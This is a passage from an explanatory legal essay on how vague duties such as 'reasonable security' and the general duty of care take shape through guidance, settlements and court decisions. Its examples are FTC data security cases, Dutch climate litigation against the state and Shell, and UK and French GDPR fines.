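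## Reasonable data security in the United States, 2000 to 2023

The United States has no general federal law on data security. The main national requirements come from a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, which Congress enacted in 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, developed it into a long list of security requirements, mostly by accusing companies one at a time and settling with them.

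The FTC had little choice but to police data security by bringing cases instead of making general rules. In 1978 it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children as unfair, and Congress shut it down for several days by refusing to fund it. In 1980 Congress also added procedural steps to the FTC's general power to make rules on unfair practices, after which the agency stopped using that power, according to Szoka (2014).

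### Broken promises and unreasonable practices

The first cases were about promises that companies had made. In 2000 the FTC accused an online pharmacy of falsely telling customers that it encrypted their information. Soon afterwards it accused the drug company Eli Lilly of breaking its privacy promises. An employee who had no experience with the program involved had sent an email to 669 people that accidentally disclosed personal information they had provided through Prozac.com.

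These cases rest on the deception theory. The FTC has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered. A successful hack doesn't prove this by itself, because the company may have kept its promises and been hacked anyway. A company can reduce its risk of a deception claim by promising less.

The unfairness theory closes that gap because it applies even if the company promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC began applying this test to weak data security in 2005, as the digital rights group CDT (2017) recounts.

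In 2012, the FTC brought complaints against a car dealer, Franklin's Budget Car, and a debt collector, EPN, which had both exposed people's records on file-sharing networks. Franklin's had told customers that it restricted access to their information, so the FTC accused it of deception. The complaint against EPN did not mention a privacy policy and alleged unfairness instead. AI developers can similarly be accused of breaking their published safety frameworks, or of failing to take reasonable precautions, whatever they had published.

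### Settlements as a kind of case law

Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, examined 154 of the FTC's privacy and security complaints, all but six of which came with a settlement. Companies had good reasons to settle, because most paid nothing and they did not have to admit wrongdoing. But many accepted obligations that lasted twenty years, and breaking a settlement order could cost up to $16,000 per violation at the time. By 2025 the maximum was more than $50,000.

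A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but Solove and Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements work like common law, the law judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes them and tries to be consistent, and lawyers use them to advise other companies. One leading privacy lawyer read every order as soon as it came out. As in common law, the requirements also became more specific over time. Early complaints alleged that a company had failed to provide "appropriate" security, but by 2014 the complaints together formed a detailed list of failings, including storing passwords in readable text, keeping data after it was needed, failing to train staff, and throwing customer records into unsecured dumpsters.

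Critics replied that nobody had tested these requirements in court. Judges hear both sides, and the losing side can appeal, whereas a company may settle a weak accusation just to avoid publicity. A settlement's terms may also suit the company that negotiated them but not its competitors. Solove and Hartzog acknowledged much of this, but pointed out that the public can comment on a settlement before it becomes final and that commissioners sometimes publish dissents. They also quoted David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who said staff would not bring a close case.

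Vladeck's point defends the FTC against the charge of unfairness to companies, but it also means the settlements are less useful as guidance. If the agency pursues only obvious failures, companies learn little from its complaints about what the law requires in closer cases. The complaints also usually allege that several failings "taken together" were unreasonable, so a company with only two of them cannot tell whether it is breaking the law. *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (Rybnicek and Wright, 2014), co-written by Joshua Wright while he was a commissioner, called for formal guidelines instead of the case-by-case method, though it was mainly about competition law.

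Solove and Hartzog were right about how lawyers use settlements. But in court, a settlement with another party is at most relevant evidence, which is the first step on the scale of hardness.

### Wyndham and the guidebook

The hotel company Wyndham was one of the few that refused to settle. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's developer. Wyndham's website promised "industry standard practices", including encryption and firewalls. The FTC alleged both deception and unfairness, but only the unfairness claim was before the appeals court.

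In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. Before courts defer to an agency's reading of a law, they require the agency to have made that reading very clear beforehand. But Wyndham had insisted that no FTC document on security deserved deference and that judges should interpret the statute themselves. The Third Circuit agreed, and concluded that Wyndham was therefore entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, which is much easier to provide. A company had fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

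This part of the decision may matter more now that *Loper Bright* has ended *Chevron* deference, as it did in 2024. If judges defer to agencies less often, companies will be able to demand the clearer warning in fewer cases.

The court read the unfairness test as a comparison of costs and benefits, much like Hand's formula. To take invented figures, suppose that better security would cost Wyndham's 90 or so hotels $15,000 each a year, or $1.35 million in total, and that a successful attack would cost customers $10 million. If the company reasonably thinks the measures would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, they would prevent $800,000 of expected loss, less than they cost. After two attacks in a year, a more realistic estimate might be a cut from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, which would prevent $4 million of expected loss. The example shows why the second attack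 mattered to the court. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, the court thought that after that attack "it should have been painfully clear" to Wyndham that its security might fail the test.

The court also pointed to the FTC's earlier complaints and to the agency's 2007 guidebook for businesses. The guidebook recommended measures such as encrypting sensitive information and checking for known weaknesses, according to Alston & Bird's *Third Circuit Affirms FTC's Authority to Regulate Data Security*. The guidebook was not binding, and ignoring it did not prove that Wyndham's security was unfair. But Wyndham could have learned from it that the FTC's experts considered such measures important, which made it harder for the company to claim surprise.

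The court had assumed that the FTC's allegations were true, and Wyndham settled in December 2015 before they could be tested at trial. It paid no fine but agreed to annual audits against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a private technical standard for protecting card data. If Wyndham obtained the required certification, the FTC would treat it as having met the settlement's duty to run a comprehensive security programme, so the private standard became a safe harbour for that company.

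### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD, a small medical laboratory that tested for cancer, also refused to settle. A music-sharing program on its billing manager's computer, which was against company policy, let strangers download a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD declined, and Tiversa later arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

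An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because the agency had not proved that consumers were harmed or likely to be. The agency's commissioners, who hear appeals from these judges, reversed the decision and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

*LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018) set aside the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed that LabMD's security had been unfair and considered only whether the order was enforceable. The order required LabMD to rebuild its whole security programme, rather than stop any specific practice, to meet what the court called "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*, 2018).

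Suppose the FTC later decided that LabMD's new programme was inadequate because it lacked a certain monitoring tool. The FTC would ask a judge to punish LabMD for disobeying the order, and the two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed the tool. Nothing in the order would settle that question, so a judge who sided with the FTC would be punishing LabMD for breaking an unwritten requirement.

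The two decisions are compatible. Wyndham was about a statute, and a company that breaks it for the first time usually faces an order to improve. LabMD was about such an order, which needs to be more precise than the statute because violating it carries penalties.

Tjoflat also remarked that a practice is unfair only if it violates a well-established legal policy found in statutes, court decisions or the Constitution. This could limit the use of guidance, because an agency guidebook is not one of those sources. On this view, a guidebook can give a company notice, as in *Wyndham*, but cannot make a practice unlawful.

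The decision also exposed a weakness in treating settlements as case law. Companies had agreed to "reasonably designed" programmes for years, yet the wording failed when one company challenged it on appeal. The FTC responded by making its orders more specific. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that new orders required particular measures such as encryption and yearly staff training, and cited *LabMD* as one reason.

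### California's 20 controls

California law requires businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices". Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, gave those words a much more definite meaning in the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016). She described the 20 security controls then listed by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, as a minimum for every organisation that handles personal information. The controls ranged from keeping an inventory of devices to testing the company's response to an attack. Harris wrote that failing to adopt all the controls relevant to an organisation "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

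That wording belongs to the fourth step on the scale, where departing from the guidance is a breach. But Harris could not change the statute by publishing a report, and the report carried a notice that it was neither legal advice nor state policy. In court it was only evidence. Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* called it an effort to "regulate-by-report". The label is fair, since a company that read the sentence about reasonable security would see a risk that the attorney general would sue if it fell short, despite the notice.

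The report was based on 657 breaches that had exposed more than 49 million records over four years. Nearly all the software flaws that attackers exploited had fixes published more than a year earlier, and encrypting portable devices could have protected the data of 2.7 million people. These findings are good evidence for installing updates and encrypting laptops, but weaker evidence that a company is careless if it omits any one of the 20 controls, because Harris's office had no comparable data on companies that had not been breached. A critic on JD Supra objected that the 20 controls contained more than 100 smaller ones and were an "aspirational ceiling" presented as a floor. The report had partly addressed this by allowing for company size. A small shop could count its computers by hand, while a large company might need software.

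The Center reorganised its list into 18 controls in 2021. Since 2020, California consumers have been able to claim damages, originally $100 to $750 each, when certain data are stolen because a business lacked reasonable security. A breach affecting 10,000 customers could therefore cost a business $1 million to $7.5 million even if none of them could prove a loss, so both sides have a strong reason to argue about what the 20 controls prove.

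### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio used some of the same documents to protect companies. Under its Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, a business that suffers a breach has a defence if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The law names several, including the Center's controls, the ISO 27000 family of technical standards, and the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. When a framework is revised, businesses have a year to adapt.

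Suppose hackers steal customer records from an Ohio furniture shop, and the customers sue it for negligence. Under the law, the shop defeats the claim if it proves that its security programme conformed to a framework. Without the law, the shop could present its compliance as evidence, but a jury might still find it careless. The defence covers only tort claims such as negligence, so it does not help if the shop broke a contract or if the FTC brings a case.

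An Ohio business that departs from the frameworks loses little except this defence, because the legislature stated that it was not creating a minimum standard. For a business that ignores them all, the frameworks remain at the first step on the scale. Compliance therefore has a much stronger legal effect than departure, while the reverse is true of the British approved codes.

This appeals to businesses, but it may leave victims without compensation when a framework is out of date. The wording also remains open-ended, since lawyers can still argue about whether a programme reasonably conformed to a framework, rather than whether security was reasonable. Other states, including Utah and Connecticut in 2021, adopted variations of the idea, and Texas and Colorado later included related defences in laws on AI.

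### The revised Safeguards Rule

A 1999 law let the FTC write data security rules for financial companies through the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers businesses such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and many car dealers, but not banks, which have their own regulators. The original 2002 version required a security programme "appropriate" to the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, and left most of the details open.

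The version the FTC adopted in 2021 is much more specific. Companies must encrypt customer information, use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and generally dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer. Unless they monitor their systems continuously, they must also have someone try to break in once a year and scan for weaknesses every six months. Many of these measures address failings that the FTC had been alleging in complaints for years, but this time companies could comment before the requirements took effect.

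The commissioners split three to two. The dissenters, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, argued that the old rule's flexibility was valuable and that detailed requirements could make companies spend money on the wrong risks. The majority kept some flexibility by exempting companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from several requirements, including the yearly penetration test. A company can also replace multi-factor authentication with something at least as secure if the person in charge of its security approves the alternative in writing.

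Most of the rule is at the fourth step, since a lender that skips the required testing breaks the law even if nobody hacks it. The exception for authentication is closer to the second step, because a company can depart from the requirement if it has recorded a good reason. The company's security chief first decides whether the reason is good enough, although the FTC can later dispute that decision.

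The FTC postponed the main deadline from December 2022 to June 2023, partly because companies could not find enough qualified security staff. Since May 2024, the rule has also required companies to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without permission. None of this applies to a hotel chain like Wyndham unless it also does financial business that the rule covers. Its security is still subject to the general ban on unfair practices, so it has to work out from complaints, settlements and a guidebook what a court would consider reasonable.

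## Climate science and the general duty of care, 2015 to 2026

Wyndham could have read a guidebook that the regulator wrote for businesses, but Dutch environmental groups had less direct guidance to cite when they asked judges to order cuts in greenhouse gases. The EU's binding emission limits for factories generally leave out carbon dioxide, so the groups turned to the Dutch Civil Code, which makes it unlawful to breach unwritten rules of proper social conduct. To show what those rules required, they relied on scientific reports, conference decisions and international principles that bound neither side.

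### From a general duty to a 25 per cent cut

The Dutch foundation Urgenda sued the state for an order to cut national emissions to 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent, below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The state had aimed for 30 per cent until 2011, when it switched to the EU's overall target of 20 per cent.

Urgenda's figures came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for 195 member governments. In 2007 the IPCC concluded that developed countries would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 for a good chance of keeping global warming below 2°C. The state replied that this range was not legally binding.

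In June 2015 the Hague District Court ordered the 25 per cent cut. It relied on the unwritten duty of care and drew on a 1965 case about an open cellar hatch, which set out a test much like Hand's formula. An appeal court upheld the order in 2018 but based it on the European Convention on Human Rights instead, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed. The Convention binds the Dutch state and protects the rights to life and to private and family life, but it does not mention greenhouse gases.

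The Supreme Court first held that, under the Convention, a state must take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to its residents, even if the harm may take decades to arrive. It also held that each state must do "its part". It rejected the defence that Dutch emissions are a tiny share of the world's, because every country could then excuse itself by pointing to the others.

To decide the Netherlands' share of emissions cuts, the court looked for what the European Court of Human Rights calls "common ground". Under this method, judges interpreting the Convention can consider texts that a state never ratified if those texts show wide agreement among countries. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol urged developed countries to raise their targets in line with the IPCC's range. Every annual conference until Paris in 2015 repeated the need for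 cuts of that size.

The state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The court answered that the climate treaties make each country responsible for its own share, and that the Netherlands, with high emissions per person, had given no reason to do less than the group. The Dutch environment minister had also told parliament in 2009 that developed countries needed to make these cuts.

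Finally, the state argued that it could cut less before 2020 and catch up later. But warming depends on total emissions over time. Imagine a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year and can emit only another 1,000 million in total. If it starts now and cuts steadily, it has 20 years to reach zero, and its emissions must fall by 5 million tonnes each year. If it waits five years, it will have used half of that total, so it will have only 10 years to reach zero and its emissions must fall twice as fast.

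The state never explained how it would manage the faster cuts, so the court held it to 25 per cent, the lowest figure in the range. This is close to the third step on the scale of hardness, because the state lost after failing to show that its alternative would meet the duty. But the Supreme Court added that judges should show restraint when the agreements are not binding, and should use this method only in "clear-cut cases".

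### The order against Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, took a similar approach against a company, Shell. In May 2021 the Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. Verfassungsblog's *Shell's Responsibility for Climate Change* (2021) called it the first judgment to hold a multinational responsible for its contribution to climate change partly on the basis of international law.

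Human rights treaties are addressed mainly to governments, so the court relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to apply the treaties to Shell. Under these principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address harm in which they are involved. The principles are not legally binding, but the court treated them as a standard of conduct for every company wherever it operates, so Shell could not wait for governments to act.

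The principles also cover harm linked to a company's products through its business relationships. That made Shell's duty much larger, because about 95 per cent of the emissions in question came from its suppliers and customers. The appeal judgment gives these figures, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases:

| Source | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Shell's own operations (scope 1) | 70 | 50 |
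| Energy that Shell buys (scope 2) | 10 | 7 |
| Suppliers and customers (scope 3) | 1,551 | 1,147 |
| Total | 1,631 | 1,204 |

A 45 per cent cut would lower the 2019 total to about 897 million tonnes. The District Court required Shell to achieve the cut in its own operations, but only to make a serious effort to achieve it among its suppliers and customers, whom it cannot fully control.

The percentage came from the IPCC's work on how to limit warming to 1.5°C. The best chance of meeting that limit required worldwide emissions to fall 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. The court applied this worldwide percentage to Shell, measuring from 2019 as the claimants had asked. It found that the company had not yet broken its duty but was likely to, according to the summary published with the Hague District Court's *Vereniging Milieudefensie v Royal Dutch Shell PLC* (2021).

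### A duty without a number

In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) dismissed Milieudefensie's claims but agreed with much of the reasoning behind them. It held that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, and that soft law can help define that duty. Besides the Guiding Principles, it cited the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and noted that Shell had endorsed both. It expected more of Shell than of most companies because Shell had been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century.

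But the court would not order a cut of 45 per cent, or any other percentage. The 45 per cent was an average for the whole world, and some industries can cut emissions faster than others. In a 2023 scenario from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, emissions from electricity fall by almost half between 2022 and 2030. Emissions from transport, for which Shell sells a lot of fuel, fall by only about a quarter.

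Shell also sells no coal, which pollutes more than gas. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year by burning another company's coal, and would emit 60,000 tonnes if it switched to Shell's gas. Switching would cut the factory's emissions by 40,000 tonnes but add 60,000 to Shell's total. A fixed cap on Shell's total could therefore discourage a sale that lowers overall emissions.

The Hague Court of Appeal then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. Milieudefensie's recalculation of various experts' estimates gave cuts of 28.5 to 51.7 per cent for oil and 30.1 to 50.5 per cent for gas between 2019 and 2030. In *Urgenda* the judges had chosen the lowest figure in a range, and Milieudefensie had asked for 25 per cent as a fallback. But Shell disputed the recalculation, and some other estimates were lower. In 2021 the International Energy Agency had projected a fall of 35 per cent for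 oil and 18 per cent for gas by 2030, and in 2023 it revised these figures to 28 and 23 per cent. The court declined to turn a changing forecast, which was never meant to set a legal limit, into a fixed one.

Shell also argued that if it sold less fuel, other suppliers would sell more. This is most plausible for fuel that Shell buys from other producers and resells, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the emissions from the fuel it sold in 2023. The court considered the argument as a possible further reason to dismiss the claim. It rejected the related argument that Shell has no influence over its customers' emissions, partly because Shell itself had set targets for those emissions.

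Shell had announced that by 2030 it would cut emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys by 50 per cent compared with 2016, slightly more than Milieudefensie wanted. By the end of 2023 it had cut them by 31 per cent. The court therefore saw no threatened breach, even though Shell had weakened other climate targets. A published plan can protect a company in court, at least if the company has started to carry it out.

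The Guiding Principles were good evidence that Shell had a duty, but they were too general to determine how much it had to cut. The climate scenarios gave numbers only for the world or for whole industries. *Urgenda* was easier because the IPCC's range was for developed countries, and the Netherlands had no obvious claim to do less than the others. Nobody could show that Shell's products and customers were representative of the world economy. A sector standard that explained how to divide the cuts among oil and gas companies would have helped Milieudefensie more than another declaration that companies must act.

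### An advisory opinion on due diligence

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, answered questions from the UN General Assembly about governments' climate obligations. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), it held unanimously that parties to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, must act with due diligence, according to the American Society of International Law. Due diligence is a duty to make a serious effort, and how much a country must do depends on its responsibilities and capabilities. The duty includes regulating private companies, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations*.

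The court relied heavily on the IPCC for the science and treated international standards, including some non-binding ones, as relevant to what due diligence requires. The Paris Agreement, a binding treaty, commits countries to keeping warming "well below 2°C" and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The court nevertheless considered 1.5°C the primary agreed goal, as IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* noted, because governments had endorsed it in later conference decisions. Those decisions, though mostly non-binding, changed how the court read the treaty.

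The ICJ's opinion is not binding either, though Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) called it authoritative guidance. National judges can use it to interpret a general duty, as the Dutch judges used the conference decisions. It would not have solved the problem in the Shell case, because it does not set a percentage by which any company must cut emissions.

### Are the judges making policy?

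The Dutch state argued in *Urgenda* that cutting emissions involves political choices that judges should not make. One such choice is how much of the cost should fall on farmers, drivers or factories. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands agreed that these choices belong to the government and parliament. But the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply the European Convention on Human Rights, even against the government. The order also set only a minimum cut and left the state to choose the measures. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in a case against Switzerland, giving governments little freedom over whether to pursue climate targets but a great deal over how to meet them.

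This answer works well for the choice of measures, but less well for the use of conference decisions. The Supreme Court acknowledged that governments had kept the targets non-binding for political reasons, including negotiating strategy. Ministers who expect judges to use such texts against them may agree only to weaker ones, much as Minnesota's judges feared in 1898 that companies would stop writing safety rules. The worry was smaller in *Urgenda* because the state had once adopted a stricter target as its own policy.

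Shell likewise argues that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, as Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) reported. The Hague Court of Appeal replied that neither the EU nor the Dutch legislature had said that companies following existing climate laws need do nothing more. Shell's stronger argument, against a fixed percentage, was that a proposal made during the drafting of a 2024 EU directive on companies' human rights and environmental duties would have made companies set absolute targets for cutting emissions, but the final text did not require this.

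The objection is stronger when a court sets a specific number than when it imposes a general duty. Judges in negligence cases have long required companies to take reasonable care. But a judge who orders one oil company to cut its sales also affects its customers and competitors, who may not be in court to argue their side. Suits seeking to halt AI development face a similar objection.

### Before the Dutch Supreme Court

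Milieudefensie appealed, arguing that a duty without a target is too weak, and the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. The court will accept no new evidence and will decide only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* expected the court's advisers to give their opinion by the end of 2026 and the ruling to follow in the first half of 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) said both might come a few months later.

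Courts elsewhere in Europe have reached different results. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, and did not accept that civil courts have a role in making companies cut emissions, according to Chambers. In June a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, as Sarliève (2026) reported in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

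In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a second case against Shell, this time demanding that the company stop drilling for new oil and gas fields. A judge could grant that without choosing a percentage. In 2024 the appeal court had said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty of care, but it did not have to decide because the first case was only about percentages.

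## "Appropriate measures" in European data protection, 2018 to 2026

The Dutch judges in the Shell case had good evidence of a duty but no suitable figure for it. Companies that hold personal data, by contrast, have thousands of pages of detailed security advice from public agencies, standards bodies and software makers, although European law requires them only to keep the data appropriately secure. Hardly any of that advice is binding, but Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has fined companies millions of pounds after comparing their systems with it.

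### What Article 32 requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, and Britain kept nearly the same text when it left the EU. Article 32 requires organisations to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to make security suit the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, what they do with the data and why, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be. The article gives encryption and regular testing as examples, but requires them only "as appropriate". It covers both controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf.

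A bakery with a mailing list can therefore do less than a company that runs pensions for millions of people. The article doesn't explain how to weigh cost against risk, and it names no technical standard.

The GDPR does give some formal weight to codes of conduct, which trade associations can write and submit to a regulator for approval, and to certification schemes that regulators approve. Under Article 32(3), following an approved code or holding an approved certificate is "an element" that can help to show compliance. Article 83 also requires regulators to consider both when they set a fine. This is much weaker than the presumption of conformity in product safety law, because an organisation that follows an approved code may still have to justify its security in full.

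Ordinary security guidance has no formal status under Article 32, but in the British cases it has mattered far more than the approved codes.

### British Airways and the missing risk assessment

In June 2018 an attacker logged in to British Airways' network with the username and password of a cargo contractor's employee. The attacker broke out of the remote-access program, found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file, and changed the airline's website so it copied customers' card details to another site. The attack may have affected about 429,600 people. The regulator, the ICO, first proposed a fine of £183 million but eventually fined the airline £20 million (*Penalty Notice*, 2020).

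The ICO went through the attack step by step and, for nearly every step, named published advice that would have helped. For the login, it cited a 2015 government guide on supplier security and a 2016 recommendation from the American standards agency NIST to use multi-factor authentication "whenever possible". The ICO's own guidance, published two months before the attack, had told organisations only to consider such a measure for users with special access.

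The airline objected that these documents were not "prescriptive requirements", and the ICO agreed. It also accepted that the airline could have protected the login in another way, for example by allowing connections only from known internet addresses. But the airline's own policy had required multi-factor authentication for all remote access since October 2017, and 13 of the 243 applications on its remote-access system did not have it. The airline said it had relied on a risk assessment to make the exception, but it could not find a copy of the assessment.

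This comes close to the second step on the scale of hardness, where departure needs reasons. A company could leave out multi-factor authentication, but it had to show that it had considered the risk and done something else instead. According to Hogan Lovells' *Five conclusions from the UK ICO's British Airways fine*, the regulator also rejected the airline's argument that Article 32 covers only the systems that process personal data. An attacker can enter through a system that holds no personal data and move from there to one that does.

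### From "consider" to "no excuse"

The next large case concerned Interserve, a construction and services group. An employee opened a phishing email in 2020, and the attack that followed compromised the data of up to 113,000 current and former staff, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *ICO issues £4.4 million fine for information security breaches*. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* fined the company for failings including outdated software and poor staff training. Interserve's antivirus software had raised an alert that nobody investigated properly.

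Slaughter and May reported that the regulator expected companies to take account of the ISO 27000 and NIST standards, and of guidance from the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government advisory agency. The regulator did not accept a shortage of money as an excuse. Allnutt (2022), in *How Secure is Secure*, noted that it wanted to see how Interserve's leaders had assessed the cost of the measures they rejected, some of which were free. Allnutt also said that the cited guidance dated from the time of the attack, and that the regulator counted Interserve's failure to follow its own policies against it.

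In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million, the regulator's first fine for a processor under the GDPR. In August 2022 attackers had entered through a customer account without multi-factor authentication and taken data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving home care. Advanced had installed multi-factor authentication on many of its systems, but not all. The ICO also criticised the company's vulnerability scanning and its slow installation of updates.

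In its 2020 penalty notice to British Airways, the ICO relied on the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to use multi-factor authentication. Advanced therefore had nearly two years to read both the advice and the notice. By 2025 the ICO's language was much firmer than "consider". *A false sense of security* (Allnutt and Wijesuriya, 2025) quotes its deputy commissioner as saying that there was "no longer any excuse" for leaving the measure off any external connection.

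### Capita: two findings in detail

On 22 March 2023 an employee of the outsourcing company Capita downloaded a malicious file. Capita's software detected it within ten minutes and raised a high-priority alert. About four and a half hours after getting in, the attacker was using an administrator account that controlled a large part of the network. Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer, and by then the attacker had reached other computers. The attacker copied data on 6,656,037 people, most of them members of pension schemes that Capita administered, and launched ransomware on 31 March.

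In its *Penalty Notice* (2025), the ICO fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million for two failings, and it used guidance differently for each.

Among other failings, Capita had not separated its administrator accounts into tiers. In a tiered network, an account that controls the central servers cannot log in to ordinary computers, where it would leave traces of its password for an attacker to steal. The National Cyber Security Centre had recommended tiering in February 2018, as part of a principle that organisations "should" apply "wherever possible". Capita gave no reason for not using tiers and had nothing equivalent in place.

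The ICO then applied the factors in Article 32. On the state of the art, it found that the advice was well established and that many suitable products were available. On risk, it pointed to the millions of people involved and the sensitivity of some of their data. On cost, it accepted that tiering such a large network would be complex and possibly expensive, but thought that Capita could afford it. Capita had also introduced a basic form of tiering while recovering from the attack, which suggested that it could have done so earlier. American courts generally don't let a jury treat repairs after an accident as proof of carelessness, but they may admit evidence of repairs to show that a precaution was feasible. The ICO used Capita's later tiering mainly to show feasibility.

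Finally, the regulator wrote that the 2018 guidance "clearly lays out the standard that should be met", and dated the breach from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. That was only 15 weeks after the guidance came out. This seems too little time for a company to reorganise such a large network, so the start date looks too early. The finding of a breach is much better supported, because Capita still had no tiers nearly five years later, and its own security testers had reported the problem three times, starting in August 2022.

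The other failing was the slow response to the alert. The ICO acknowledged that no guidance specified exact response times, so it judged Capita against its own target of responding to 95 per cent of such alerts within an hour. Capita had responded within an hour to fewer than 30 per cent of them in every month since November 2022, and often had only one analyst on duty.

Capita objected that the target was internal and deliberately ambitious, and that no law or contract required it. Minnesota's judges raised the same worry about company rules in 1898, because a company that will be judged by its targets has a reason to set easy ones. The ICO responded by checking the targets of 16 other providers of the same service, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over an hour. This evidence of industry custom makes the finding much stronger, since a response after 58 hours would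 have missed all of them. A response within four hours would probably have been fast enough to contain the attack.

Capita was also certified under ISO 27001, the best-known technical standard for managing information security, but the certificate did not protect the company. The regulator listed the standard among those it had consulted and quoted parts that Capita had not followed.

### A water company and a shorter notice

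The attack on South Staffordshire, a water company, started with a phishing email in September 2020. The attacker did little for 20 months, then moved through the network and stole data on 633,887 people, which later appeared on the dark web. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) imposed a fine of £963,900.

Like Capita, the company had not properly restricted its administrator accounts. In December 2021 its security contractor was monitoring only 5 per cent of its systems. The company was still using Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015, and could not produce a vulnerability scan from the 20 months before May 2022. For most of these failings, the ICO quoted guidance, described what the company had not done, and concluded that this broke Article 32. It did not discuss what each measure would have cost or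 whether another measure could have replaced it.

There was less need for that discussion because the company had admitted the breach in 2023, and few people would defend monitoring only 5 per cent of a network. But other companies will read the notice for advice, much as American lawyers read the Federal Trade Commission's settlements, and they will find recommendations that work like requirements. The regulator encouraged this reading. One of its directors said, "Proactive security is a legal requirement, not an optional extra," according to Hits Radio's *South Staffordshire Water fined after hackers leak customer details on dark web*. The ICO's *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026) referred other organisations to the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance and to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme.

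### French password rules

France's regulator, the CNIL, relies on guidance more openly. In September 2022 it fined Infogreffe, which runs a website for official company records, €250,000. Part of the case concerned passwords, which the site limited to eight characters and emailed to users in readable form. The CNIL had published a recommendation on passwords in 2017. It accepts that its recommendations are not binding, but treats them as describing elementary precautions and the state of the art, which organisations must consider under Article 32. On this reading, a company that ignores the recommendation breaches Article 32.

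The Infogreffe case began with a user's complaint rather than a successful attack, so it is harder to accuse the regulator of hindsight. Fines can be much larger after an attack. In January 2026 the CNIL fined the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile a total of €42 million, partly because staff working remotely could log in too easily.

### Who has to prove what

In 2019 hackers published data they had stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, covering more than six million people. One of those people sued the agency for about €510, fearing that somebody would misuse the data. A Bulgarian court dismissed the claim, partly because the claimant had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply Article 32.

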